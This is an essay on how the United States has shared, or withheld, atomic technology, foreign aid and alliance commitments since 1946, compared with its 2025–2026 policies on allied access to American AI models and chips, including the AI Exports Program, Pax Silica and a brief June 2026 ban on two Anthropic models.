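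Britain had begun planning an atomic programme before the McMahon Act passed, so American secrecy was not the only reason it built a bomb. But Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued in October 1946 that Britain needed its own weapon so that an American secretary of state could not talk down to future British foreign secretaries. A small group of ministers approved the bomb in January 1947, and Britain tested one off the Australian coast in October 1952. Churchill, prime minister again, hoped the test would impress the Americans enough to make them share more. Four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen device hundreds of times as powerful.

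### Sharing reactors before weapons

Washington had always treated some atomic products differently from the bomb. The 1946 Act prohibited giving uranium or plutonium fuel to foreign governments, but it set no such rule for the radioactive by-products that doctors and biologists used. From 1947 the United States shipped these abroad, beginning with Australia. Later changes followed the same division between useful products and the knowledge needed to make a weapon:

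| Year | What the United States agreed to share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Radioactive by-products for medicine and research | Approved foreign scientists |
| 1948 | Information in nine areas, excluding weapons | Britain and Canada |
| 1951 | Some secret data on producing atomic fuel | Mainly Canada |
| 1954 | Reactors, fuel and civilian technology | Any country that signed an agreement |
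| 1954 | Facts about weapons needed for joint military planning | NATO allies |
| 1958 | Weapons designs and a submarine reactor | Britain |

The largest offer began with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He proposed that governments with atomic material give some of it to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. The Soviet Union had tested its first thermonuclear device that August, and Eisenhower wanted neutral countries to associate the United States with something other than bombs. Congress rewrote the atomic energy law in 1954, and within a few years dozens of countries had signed agreements for research reactors or fuel. Recipients promised to use the reactors and fuel only for peaceful purposes and to accept inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, later took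 over much of the inspection work.

Peaceful and military uses of atomic technology were never as separate as the promises implied. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had warned of this problem in 1946, when it concluded that promises and inspection would not be enough to keep national reactors peaceful.

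Congress took longer to allow the sharing of weapons designs. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which suggested that its rockets could soon reach American cities. Eisenhower met Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that month and promised to seek a change in the law. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb in November. In mid-1958 Congress passed an amendment that allowed the president to share weapons designs only with an ally that had already made substantial progress on its own weapons. Only Britain met this condition, and the two countries signed their agreement on 3 July.

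By then the United States was giving up much less than it would have in 1946. Britain and the Soviet Union could both make hydrogen bombs, so American designs made Britain's weapons better and cheaper without turning it into a nuclear power. The United States also benefited from the exchange, receiving more than five tons of British plutonium over the next two decades in return for enriched uranium and tritium, a gas used in hydrogen bombs. France tested a bomb in 1960 but received no comparable agreement, although Washington gave it some secret help in the 1970s.

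### The comparison with AI

In June 2026 the Trump administration directed the American company Anthropic to deny foreigners its two most capable AI models, as Kerry (2026) describes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*. It later reversed the decision. The Economist's *Donald Trump's blocking of Anthropic is capricious and chaotic* (2026) compared the order to the McMahon Act, which cut off Britain, a contributor to the bomb, until it showed that it could build its own. The case resembles wartime Britain's in that, according to The Spectator Australia, Britain's AI safety institute had spent weeks helping Anthropic test the model before the British lost access to it.

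The McMahon Act, however, kept allies from learning how to make a bomb, whereas the 2026 order stopped them from using a finished product that the company would still have controlled. A model's weights are the nearer equivalent of a bomb design. On this comparison, the order was stricter than American atomic policy after 1954, when Washington let even neutral countries have reactors.

But the same AI model that writes software for a bank might also break into the bank's computers, whereas a hospital's radioactive iodine cannot destroy a city. The Economist reported a senator's account that one of the restricted models had broken into almost all of an American spy agency's classified systems within hours. If such accounts are accurate, access alone can give a country some military power, and Eisenhower's line between reactors and weapons would be much harder to draw for AI.

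Atomic technology was also owned differently from AI. The McMahon Act of 1946 gave the American government ownership of all atomic fuel and control of all atomic secrets, so no company lost foreign customers when Congress stopped the exchange. AI companies sell their models abroad and employ many foreigners, so Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in The Economist, thought the ban untenable. She said it would prevent an affected company from doing further research. The ban's quick reversal supports her, whereas Congress took twelve years to undo the McMahon Act for Britain.

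It is also unclear whether the United States has anything like its atomic monopoly in AI today. The Economist put China about a year behind, but according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, quoted in Prospect, the gap in model performance has effectively closed. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy, notes that a rival's progress in AI would be hard to detect. In 1949 aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet atomic test within days, and some American officials still did not want to believe it.

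The atomic monopoly lasted four years, but an AI lead might last longer, because an AI system that could improve its successors might widen its owner's lead in a way that a bomb could not. An ally denied access would also find it harder to build its own, as Britain did. Britain had its own atomic scientists and a stockpile of uranium that the Americans wanted, but most countries today would need American chips to train a rival model. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, also quoted in The Economist, doubts that a government that refuses its allies a model would sell them enough chips to build their own.

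## American aid and alliances after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the United States lost the rival that had shaped its policy since the late 1940s. If rivalry was the main reason Washington had shared its gains, it should have shared less afterward. American foreign aid did fall by more than half as a share of national income between 1990 and 1997. But in the same decade the United States promised to defend more countries, accepted trade rulings that could go against it, and lent Mexico billions of dollars to prevent a default. In 2025, the United States had a strong rival in China but cut its aid by more in one year than any donor ever had.

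### Calls for a new Marshall Plan

In the summer of 1991, while Mikhail Gorbachev still governed the Soviet Union, Graham Allison and Robert Blackwill of Harvard University proposed "a bargain of Marshall Plan proportions" in a Foreign Affairs article, *America's Stakes in the Soviet Union's Future*. The United States, Europe and Japan would together give $15 billion to $20 billion a year in grants for three years. In return, Soviet leaders would cut the government's deficit, legalise private business, free prices and sell off state firms. The donors would pay in steps as the reforms went ahead. Allison and Blackwill copied the Marshall Plan's rule that recipients must first agree on a joint programme, which here meant an agreement between Moscow and the Soviet republics.

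The $24 billion aid package for Russia would have cost only 0.2% of the G7's combined output, according to the Financial Post's *Aid package gives Russia a boost* (1992). The Marshall Plan cost a little over 1% of American output alone.

Allison and Blackwill argued for aid on security grounds. The United States had spent some $5 trillion meeting the Soviet military challenge, and they feared civil war in a country with 30,000 nuclear weapons. They admitted that aid was more likely to fail than to succeed, but thought the stakes justified trying. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) objected that the Soviet economy faced severe hardship under any programme, and that people would blame the West for their suffering if the West had imposed the conditions. It recommended humanitarian and technical help and associate membership of the IMF. The G7 governments chose a similar course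 in July, and Gorbachev got a special association with the IMF but no large grants.

The Harvard economist Jeffrey Sachs had belonged to the group that worked out a fuller version of the grand bargain, Allison and Yavlinsky's *Window of Opportunity* (1991). By January 1992 he was advising the new Russian government. The government had inherited about $66 billion of debt and had little more than $2 billion in gold and foreign currency, according to the IMF's *Russia*, a chapter of the Fund's official history. Sachs asked Western governments for about $6 billion in food and medicine, $6 billion in loans for imports and $5 billion to stabilise the rouble, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported. Excluding the rouble fund, his request came to about $12 billion, less than the roughly $17 billion that the IMF's own staff later estimated Russia needed for 1992.

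### What Russia received

On 1 April 1992 President George H. W. Bush and the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, announced a one-year package of $24 billion. Bush said the stakes were "as high for us now as any" that Americans had faced that century. The IMF's history shows how the total was made up and what became of it:

| Part of the package | $ billion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fund to stabilise the rouble | 6 | Never came into being |
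| Loans from the IMF and World Bank | 4.5 | Far smaller, because Russia missed the conditions |
| Postponed debt payments | 2.5 | Creditors had already agreed this in January |
| Aid from individual G7 governments | 11 | Much of it not yet in any budget, and slow to arrive |

The American share was $5 billion. Congress had to approve only a small part of it, mainly $300 million in credits for buying American goods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aid Package Like Bailout of Corporation*. In 1948, by contrast, Truman had to persuade Congress to vote billions in new money.

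In early 1994 the IMF's managing director, Michel Camdessus, claimed that the West had made at least $58 billion available to Russia over two years. Sachs, who had just resigned as an adviser, disputed the figure in *The IMF's phony figures on aid to Russia* (1994). By his account, $31 billion of it was Soviet debt that Russia had not paid on time, and another $4 billion was money Germany had promised for moving Soviet troops home. Western governments had supplied $20 billion, mostly as short-term trade credits that Russia had to repay at market rates, and the IMF and World Bank had supplied the remaining $3 billion. Russia had to keep the $1 billion that the IMF lent in 1992 in the bank and could not spend it.

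Sachs thought that perhaps $2 billion of the total was grants, and that about half of that went to Western consultants. He had a reputation to defend, since critics blamed Russia's hardship on the reforms he had recommended. But an unpaid debt is not a gift, and even if he was wrong by several billion dollars, grants were a tiny part of the total, compared with more than 90% of Marshall aid.

The Congressional Research Service (1994) blamed Russian policy more than Western caution. It found that Russia had carried out a successful stabilisation policy only in the first quarter of 1992. Russia had not yet joined the IMF, so the finding also gives Sachs some support, because the reformers took the most painful step first, freeing most prices that January, and Western aid did not follow. The two explanations are hard to separate, because governments held back aid when reform stalled, and reformers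 lost ground partly because they had no aid to show. Washington also had less reason to be lenient than with France and Italy in the late 1940s, when communists stood to gain if American aid stopped. The IMF lent Russia much more later in the decade, but Russia defaulted on part of its debt in August 1998.

Russia is an awkward test of whether a dominant power is generous without a rival, because Russia was the former rival, and aid that rebuilt its industry might also have rebuilt its power. Still, the United States had paid for the recovery of Germany and Japan only a few years after fighting them, once it wanted them as allies against Moscow. In 1992 it had nobody to recruit Russia against. According to The Transnational's *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (2023), a recession and a budget deficit added to Bush's reluctance to give aid. He also had little time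 to act before he lost the election that November.

Congress moved faster where it saw danger. In late 1991 it passed the Nunn-Lugar programme, which let the Pentagon spend $400 million on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Assistance to the Former Soviet Union 1991-2001* traces the law to concern about how instability would affect the region's nuclear arsenal. Security therefore still motivated American aid after the rivalry ended, but this money went to guarding warheads rather than rebuilding an economy.

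### Did aid fall because the rival had gone?

The usual measure of aid is official development assistance, the grants and cheap loans that governments give for the development of poorer countries, excluding military aid. The figures below up to 2016 come from IndexMundi's *United States*, which reprints data from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that succeeded the OEEC in 1961. The last two figures come directly from the OECD.

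| Year | American aid as a share of national income | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 0.60% | Competition with Moscow for newly independent countries |
| 1973 | 0.20% | Eased relations with Moscow, withdrawal from Vietnam |
| 1985 | 0.24% | Renewed Cold War tension |
| 1990 | 0.21% | Soviet bloc breaking up |
| 1997 | 0.09% | No great-power rival |
| 2005 | 0.23% | Wars in Iraq and Afghanistan |
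| 2016 | 0.19% | Growing rivalry with China |
| 2024 | 0.23% | War in Ukraine, open rivalry with China |
| 2025 | 0.09% | USAID closed, open rivalry with China |

About three-quarters of the fall in the aid share between 1963 and 1997 took place before the Cold War ended. The share dropped by two-thirds between 1963 and 1973, even though the Soviet Union was at least as well armed at the end of that period as at the start. Having a rival therefore did not guarantee steady aid, even during the Cold War.

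The economists Boschini and Olofsgård (2001), in *Foreign Aid*, tried to measure how much Cold War rivalry had contributed to aid. They studied 17 donor countries from 1970 to 1997 and used the military spending of the Warsaw Pact, and after 1990 of Russia alone, to represent the threat that donors felt. They estimated how each donor's aid varied with this threat, allowing for the donor's income, population and aid in the previous year. In theory, the end of the threat could have raised aid, because governments that needed less for defence could have given more to the poor. A fall in aid would suggest that security had been the stronger motive.

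In one study's fullest estimate, a 10% rise in Eastern military spending went with about 6% more aid in the same year during the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s the relationship disappeared. The study concluded that donors had lost this motive for aid altogether, rather than just feeling less threatened. Changes in budget deficits, unemployment and new aid to Eastern Europe did not explain the fall in aid. The effect of Eastern military spending was largest for the United States, though that estimate rests on only 28 years of data. The study found no clear effect for Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, which are reputed to care less about strategy when giving aid.

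The study's main weakness is that the threat was the same for every donor in a given year, so its 17 countries give 459 observations of aid but only 28 of the threat. Anything else that changed around 1990 could produce the same pattern. When Boschini and Olofsgård corrected for this, the result became only weakly significant. The OECD's 1999 report, summarised in *Official development assistance rises, although few countries meet UN target*, instead linked a 21% real fall in donors' aid between 1992 and 1997 to the recession of 1992–93 and the budget cuts that followed. The Congressional Research Service (2025) attributes the American decline to both the end of the Cold War and a deficit reduction law, which seems the most reasonable reading.

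The evidence on which countries received the money is less clear. An early version of the study found that countries with American military aid received extra development aid in the 1970s and 1980s but not in the 1990s. The published version, Boschini and Olofsgård (2007), reports no robust effect. Olofsgård, Perrotta Berlin and Frot (2013), in *Aid Effectiveness in Times of Political Change*, found that strategic and commercial interests strongly influenced aid to the former communist countries in the early 1990s but much less afterwards. Donors seem to have been most self-interested when establishing themselves in new recipient countries.

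A rival can also change the purpose of aid without changing the amount. Lee (2022) argues in *Foreign Aid, Development, and US Strategic Interests in the Cold War* that before the 1970s, a period that includes the Marshall Plan, the United States tried to make its allies richer so that they could resist communism. Studies based on later data have mostly found that the United States rewarded governments for anti-communist policies, whether or not their economies grew.

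### What the United States went on sharing

NATO had sixteen members when the Soviet Union dissolved and has had 32 since 2024. Washington had not planned this expansion. In February 1990 Secretary of State James Baker told Gorbachev that the alliance would move "not one inch eastward", and the National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion* (2017) includes documents showing that several Western leaders considered and rejected Eastern European membership at that time. No treaty contained such a promise, and people still argue about whether Baker's assurance covered more than Germany. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic asked to join, and the Senate approved their membership 80 to 19 in 1998.

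NATO's new members wanted protection from Russia, so the alliance still had something of a rival. But Russia was weak, and the United States could extend a generous guarantee at little immediate cost while cutting its troops in Europe from more than 300,000 to about 100,000 over the decade. American politicians also wanted to consolidate the new democracies, and some wanted the votes of Americans with Eastern European roots.

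In late 1994, Congress approved the World Trade Organization (WTO) by large majorities, even though there was no longer a Soviet Union to fear and it had never voted on the International Trade Organization during the Cold War. Governments that lost a dispute could no longer block the ruling, as they could under the earlier agreement, GATT. In 2003 President George W. Bush withdrew tariffs on steel after losing such a case. American exporters had wanted enforceable rules, and drug and film companies got stronger protection for patents and copyrights in poorer countries. Commercial motives were enough to make the United States share its gains here, but its commitment weakened when Americans came to dislike the rulings. From 2017 Washington blocked every appointment to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

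Mexico got help faster than Russia had. After it devalued the peso in December 1994, investors fled and the government came close to default. President Bill Clinton asked Congress for $40 billion in loan guarantees, and when Congress balked, he offered up to $20 billion from a Treasury fund he could use without congressional approval. Mexico pledged its oil export income as security, borrowed about $12.5 billion, and repaid it by January 1997, three years early. The Treasury earned more than $500 million in interest. Washington was worried about losing an export market and about more migration across its southern border, not about a rival power. But the rescue was a secured loan that made a profit, and the public still disliked it.

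The best example of the United States sharing its gains without a great-power rival is PEPFAR, the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. George W. Bush announced it in January 2003, when few Africans with HIV could get treatment, and promised $15 billion over five years. The State Department credits the programme with saving about 25 million lives. Evangelical Christians and AIDS activists both campaigned for it, and Bush regarded it as a moral duty. Some officials also argued that the epidemic could destabilise African states, but no other power was competing with the United States to treat their citizens. At first much of the money had to be spent on branded drugs, which benefited American manufacturers, but cheaper generics soon replaced them.

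PEPFAR shows that ideas and domestic politics can be sufficient motives for aid. But it cost only about $3 billion a year at the start, or 0.03% of American output. The Marshall Plan was roughly forty times larger relative to the economy.

### Aid and alliances in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration froze most foreign aid when it took office in January 2025. In July it closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run most civilian aid since 1961, after accusing it of wasting taxpayers' money on programmes that did not serve American interests (Malay Mail, 2026). The State Department took over the remaining aid programmes while planning to cut up to 3,448 of its own staff, about 18% of the total, according to CSIS's *The Ground*.

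The OECD (2026) estimates that American aid fell 56.9% after inflation in 2025, to $29.0 billion, just below Germany's $29.1 billion. A separate OECD data note reports that aid to Ukraine dropped by 91% and core contributions to the United Nations system by 87%. Pew Research Center's *U.S. foreign aid is plunging in second Trump administration* (2026) uses a broader measure and finds that agencies paid out $47.3 billion in the fiscal year ending September 2025, the least in more than two decades. That year included almost four months of the previous administration, and Pew expected the next total to be lower. AMES News' *US foreign aid plunging* (2026) puts aid in the first half of 2026 at less than $7 billion, though agencies may not yet have reported every payment.

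*The Triumph of Realism in Foreign Aid* quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio as saying that "foreign aid is not charity" and that it exists to advance the national interest. Supporters of aid largely agree with that purpose. The Center for Global Development's *Unilateral Disarmament Is Not in Our Interest* argues that Congress passed the Marshall Plan as an investment, although the country still had debts from a world war and could easily have refused. The dispute is about whether aid advances the national interest, and the returns on alliances and goodwill are hard to measure.

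The administration applied the same test to rich allies. In April 2025 it announced tariffs of 20% on the European Union and 24% on Japan, and settled for 15% on most goods that summer after Japan promised to finance $550 billion of investment in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them, and Trump imposed new ones under a different law. Stephen Miran, then chairman of his Council of Economic Advisers, had explained the reasoning in a speech in April 2025. He argued that the United States supplies the world with military protection and a reserve currency, and that other countries should share the cost. Olson and Zeckhauser had already explained why the largest ally tends to pay more than its share. Miran said other countries could contribute by accepting tariffs without retaliating, buying more American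 goods, building factories in the United States or sending money to the Treasury.

Trump said in March 2025 that he would not defend allies that paid too little for defence. That June, at The Hague, NATO members agreed to raise their spending target from 2% of output to 5% by 2035, with 3.5% for armed forces and 1.5% for related needs such as roads, ports and cyber defence. Small allies had long believed that Washington could not risk abandoning them, and Trump's threat probably made them less sure. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already pushed up their budgets, so he deserves only part of the credit. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight European countries, including Denmark, because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland, but he dropped the threat within days. A 2023 law prevents a president from leaving NATO without the consent of Congress or two-thirds of the Senate,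 but it cannot ensure that a president would be willing to defend an ally.

### Why rivalry with China was not enough

American aid fell from 0.23% of national income in 2024 to 0.09% in 2025. The change of government largely explains the drop, since Washington's rivalry with China was about as intense in both years. A president who doubted that aid brought any benefit was able to end most of it in a few months, with little resistance from Congress.

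Competition with China did affect where the administration wanted to spend. Under the State Department's plan for 2026 to 2030, 40% of the aid budget would go to the western hemisphere and East Asia in 2026, more than four times their present share, according to the OECD. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cited China as a reason the United States could no longer focus on European security. In the 1940s American officials feared Moscow most in Europe, so the rivalry that made aid necessary also directed it to the richest potential partners, whereas competition with China gives Europe a weaker claim on American resources.

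In 1947 French and Italian voters might have elected communists, whereas no American ally in 2025 seemed likely to adopt China's system of government. Europe and Japan had also become industrial competitors, so a tariff on their cars could appeal to American voters, as a tariff on the bankrupt Europe of 1947 could not. Poorer countries have more opportunity to turn to Chinese lenders, and critics of the aid cuts expect some to do so. But aid might not keep them loyal. Devpolicy Blog's *All geopolitics is local* (2024) cites the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who thought aid won influence only where donor and recipient already shared a political outlook.

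Rivalry may also take time to produce generosity. Truman cut off Lend-Lease in August 1945, and Marshall did not propose the plan in his Harvard speech until June 1947, 22 months later. By October 2026 the second Trump administration had been in office for almost as long.

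## Allied access to American AI in 2025 and 2026

While cutting foreign aid, the Trump administration was trying to get other countries to use American AI. In July 2025 it announced a programme to promote AI exports, and that December it founded Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the chips, minerals and factories AI depends on. But in June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two of the most capable American models, then lifted the ban eighteen days later. Throughout this period, the United States led in AI but still had serious competitors.

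### How far ahead the United States is

"We are leading everybody by a lot," Trump said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. The Economist and Stanford's AI Index disagree about whether China's models are a year behind or have all but caught up. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Berlin think tank GPPi, in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), describes several recent ones as competing near the frontier.

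The gap between open and closed models also depends on the task. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that some open models are closing in on the best closed ones in tests of hacking skill, though closed models still reason better about how to exploit a flaw. Other writers often say open models lag by months, but RUSI considers the evidence for that figure contested.

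The American lead in chips is easier to defend but has also shrunk. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written before the European Union joined the group, reports that early in Joe Biden's presidency Washington aimed to stay four or five years ahead of China. It puts the current lead at six to eighteen months but does not explain how it got that figure. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Elcano calls this a concession to Nvidia, which uses its foreign revenue to pay for the next generation of chips.

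The United States also cannot make advanced chips alone. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print them, and Taiwan and South Korea manufacture most of them. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, cites International Energy Agency data showing that China is the largest refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. Several of these countries could badly disrupt American AI by withholding what they supply, so the American lead is not decisive.

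### The American AI Exports Program

The Commerce Department's programme invites groups of companies to put together complete AI systems for foreign buyers. The rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Each group, or consortium, must be able to supply chips and other infrastructure, data processing, AI models, security and applications for uses such as health care or farming. The main conditions are these:

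- Leadership. An American company must lead the consortium.
- Hardware. American content should make up at least 51% of its value, although officials can make exceptions.
- Models. Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. For open-weight models, it is enough for such a company to adapt, install and support them.
- China. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern", which in practice mainly means China. Chinese open-weight models are also excluded.
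- Foreign champions. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models, but only in its own country. GPPi gives the example of the French company Mistral, which could supply the models in a package for France.

American diplomats then offer the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies. A consortium may also get an introduction to federal lenders and a faster decision on export licences, which is valuable only because Washington restricts the exports. The government guarantees neither a licence nor a loan.

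Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what the department had expected (IANS, 2026, *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*). But former Commerce officials told Politico that the number was far below expectations. The department chose 33 consortia on 16 November. Their 19 lead companies include Microsoft and IBM, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. By then the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence". From 30 November companies could also apply with a single deal and supply only the parts that the buyer wanted (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

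Critics doubt that the AI exports programme adds much. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to use it as a tool of foreign policy and to stop approving deals that companies would make anyway. GPPi notes that American AI companies already seem to sell abroad easily. It adds that, on a less charitable reading, Washington could make access to restricted chips or models depend on buying the rest of the system from American companies.

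### Pax Silica

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain signed the founding declaration with the United States in December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The United Arab Emirates and Qatar joined in January and India in February. The European Union signed on 25 June, when Germany and Argentina also appeared among the new signatories. The Standard counted 26 signatories by November.

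At first, Washington seemed to choose Pax Silica's members for their place in the most advanced part of the chip industry. Elcano gave this as the reason for India's absence from the founding group, but India joined about two months later. In the nonbinding *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology, including frontier models. They also agree to cooperate on protecting sensitive technology and to reduce "excessive dependencies", a phrase aimed mainly at China.

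The other benefits are small so far. At a summit in June, American officials committed to $50 million in foreign assistance, a platform called Pax Pass to speed trade in AI components, and a training scheme with Stanford University (IANS, 2026, *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*). ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* criticized the group for not yet announcing any clear, practical partnerships with business and urged it to do so by its first anniversary.

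Partners supply things the United States lacks or wants more of. Japan makes chip materials, South Korea makes memory chips, Australia mines minerals, and the Emirates and Singapore have large investment funds. The Philippines, which expects to join Pax Silica by the end of 2026, has offered a 4,000-acre site for electronics factories. Protesters there say the project could damage the environment and displace farming and fishing communities, according to Philstar's *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

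### Compared with Marshall aid

Neither programme is a new Marshall Plan, although each resembles part of it:

| | Marshall Plan | AI Exports Program | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| What partners receive | Food, materials and machinery | The chance to buy a complete AI system | $50 million in assistance, some joint projects and a promise to try to provide access |
| Who pays | American taxpayers, mostly through grants | The buyer, perhaps with a federal loan | Mainly members and private investors |
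| Who plans | Recipients together, subject to American approval | American companies, with approval from Commerce | Officials from member countries |
| Limits on the rival | Restrictions on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc | No Chinese suppliers or models | Cooperation on protecting technology |

The largest difference from the Marshall Plan is who pays. The American government paid for most Marshall aid, but if a Kenyan hospital bought a $1 million AI package today, Kenya would have to earn or borrow the dollars to pay the American companies. The $50 million for Pax Silica is less than the Marshall Plan provided in an average week, even before adjusting for inflation.

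Marshall recipients also had a say in dividing the aid, whereas buyers under the exports programme choose from options that Americans have already set. Pax Silica came closer to joint planning on 15 November 2026, when ten members, not including the European Union, signed a declaration in San Francisco (reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They proposed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and the security of AI systems.

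The conditions are the closest parallel to the Marshall Plan, whose recipients also had to favour American suppliers and limit their trade with the East. But Europeans kept the steel mills that the ECA helped to pay for, while customers who use American models over the internet can lose access overnight.

### The June directive

In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Under Project Glasswing, those organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. On 2 June the company announced that 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access. On the same day Trump signed an executive order asking companies to show certain new models to the American government before anyone else. The threshold for which models it covers is classified.

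On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily separate foreigners from Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone.

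The letter cited technologies essential to national security. According to RUSI, the government and Anthropic also disagreed about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that adversaries might exploit. Officials feared misuse by Chinese and Russian military intelligence, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

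Those fears do not fully explain why the order covered allies, even Britain, which had helped to test one of the models. A narrower ban might have been easy to evade, since a Chinese agent could sign up through a company in London. But the government could have excluded the public and let in a few allied institutions, as it did for American ones on 26 June, when it let more than 100 trusted companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

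The administration lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, but Axios noted that the Commerce Department could still withdraw access when it chose. The European Union had signed the Pax Silica declaration five days earlier, when its citizens could use neither model.

Allied officials responded cautiously. An EU spokesman said the bloc wanted to discuss access to Mythos, but that its laws were "not up for negotiation". He said the EU was using an OpenAI model for cyber defence in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, a senior Emirati diplomat, told Axios that trusted partners should help to set the controls instead of having them imposed. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that by the time NATO leaders met in Ankara in July, Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyberattacks.

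RUSI criticised who decided and how, more than secrecy itself. The European Union can also demand access to a model, but under a published law, whereas the American order of 2 June relied on a secret threshold. People on the wrong side of such a threshold have no way to appeal. RUSI also expected restrictions to push other countries towards their own models or Chinese ones. A group of British companies, including the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, had already announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme was building on the Chinese model Qwen.

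Britain built its own bomb after the McMahon Act, but a country without the chips to train a frontier model has the easier option of downloading a Chinese one. The Chinese model may be somewhat worse than the best American one, but it is free and Washington cannot switch it off. "We'll build around what we can't," A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios, describing how governments now think about American technology.

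### Britain's AI Security Institute

The next dispute was about testing. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and American developers voluntarily agree to give it models before release so that it can check them for dangers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard reported that the official reason was to make sure American models were secure before the United States shared them with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies".

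The request came to light while Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was in New York proposing that Britain act as an "honest broker" on AI rules. His government played down the damage, saying that it was still working closely with Washington and that "no country can tackle" the risks alone. But the institute said in a letter that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to its newest model, Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. By late September Anthropic had twice in a month declined to submit a model, Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

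The administration reversed its request in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III. On 12 October he announced that the institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

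Britain regained access by asking, without having to build a rival model first. It also offered something in return, since the institute's tests can find problems that an American company would want to fix. But Britain has no legal claim to this access, which still depends on voluntary agreements with companies and the goodwill of the White House.

### After the November elections

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, but it will not meet until January, so any early effect on policy had to be indirect. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), mentions predictions that Congress will closely examine how the administration prevents chips from reaching China. Later in November the administration tightened its chip controls. It also approved a very large chip sale that month.

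A Chinese company that cannot import advanced American chips can still rent time on them in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to supply data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can therefore put chips in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean competitor needs one.

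The bureau announced the rule on 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration. The rule also affected two other signatories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless the parties have prior approval, and that chip designers based in Israel cannot get one of the statuses that make it easier to have advanced chips manufactured. The rule did remove one restriction, a Biden-era licence requirement for exporting model weights, which the government had never enforced.

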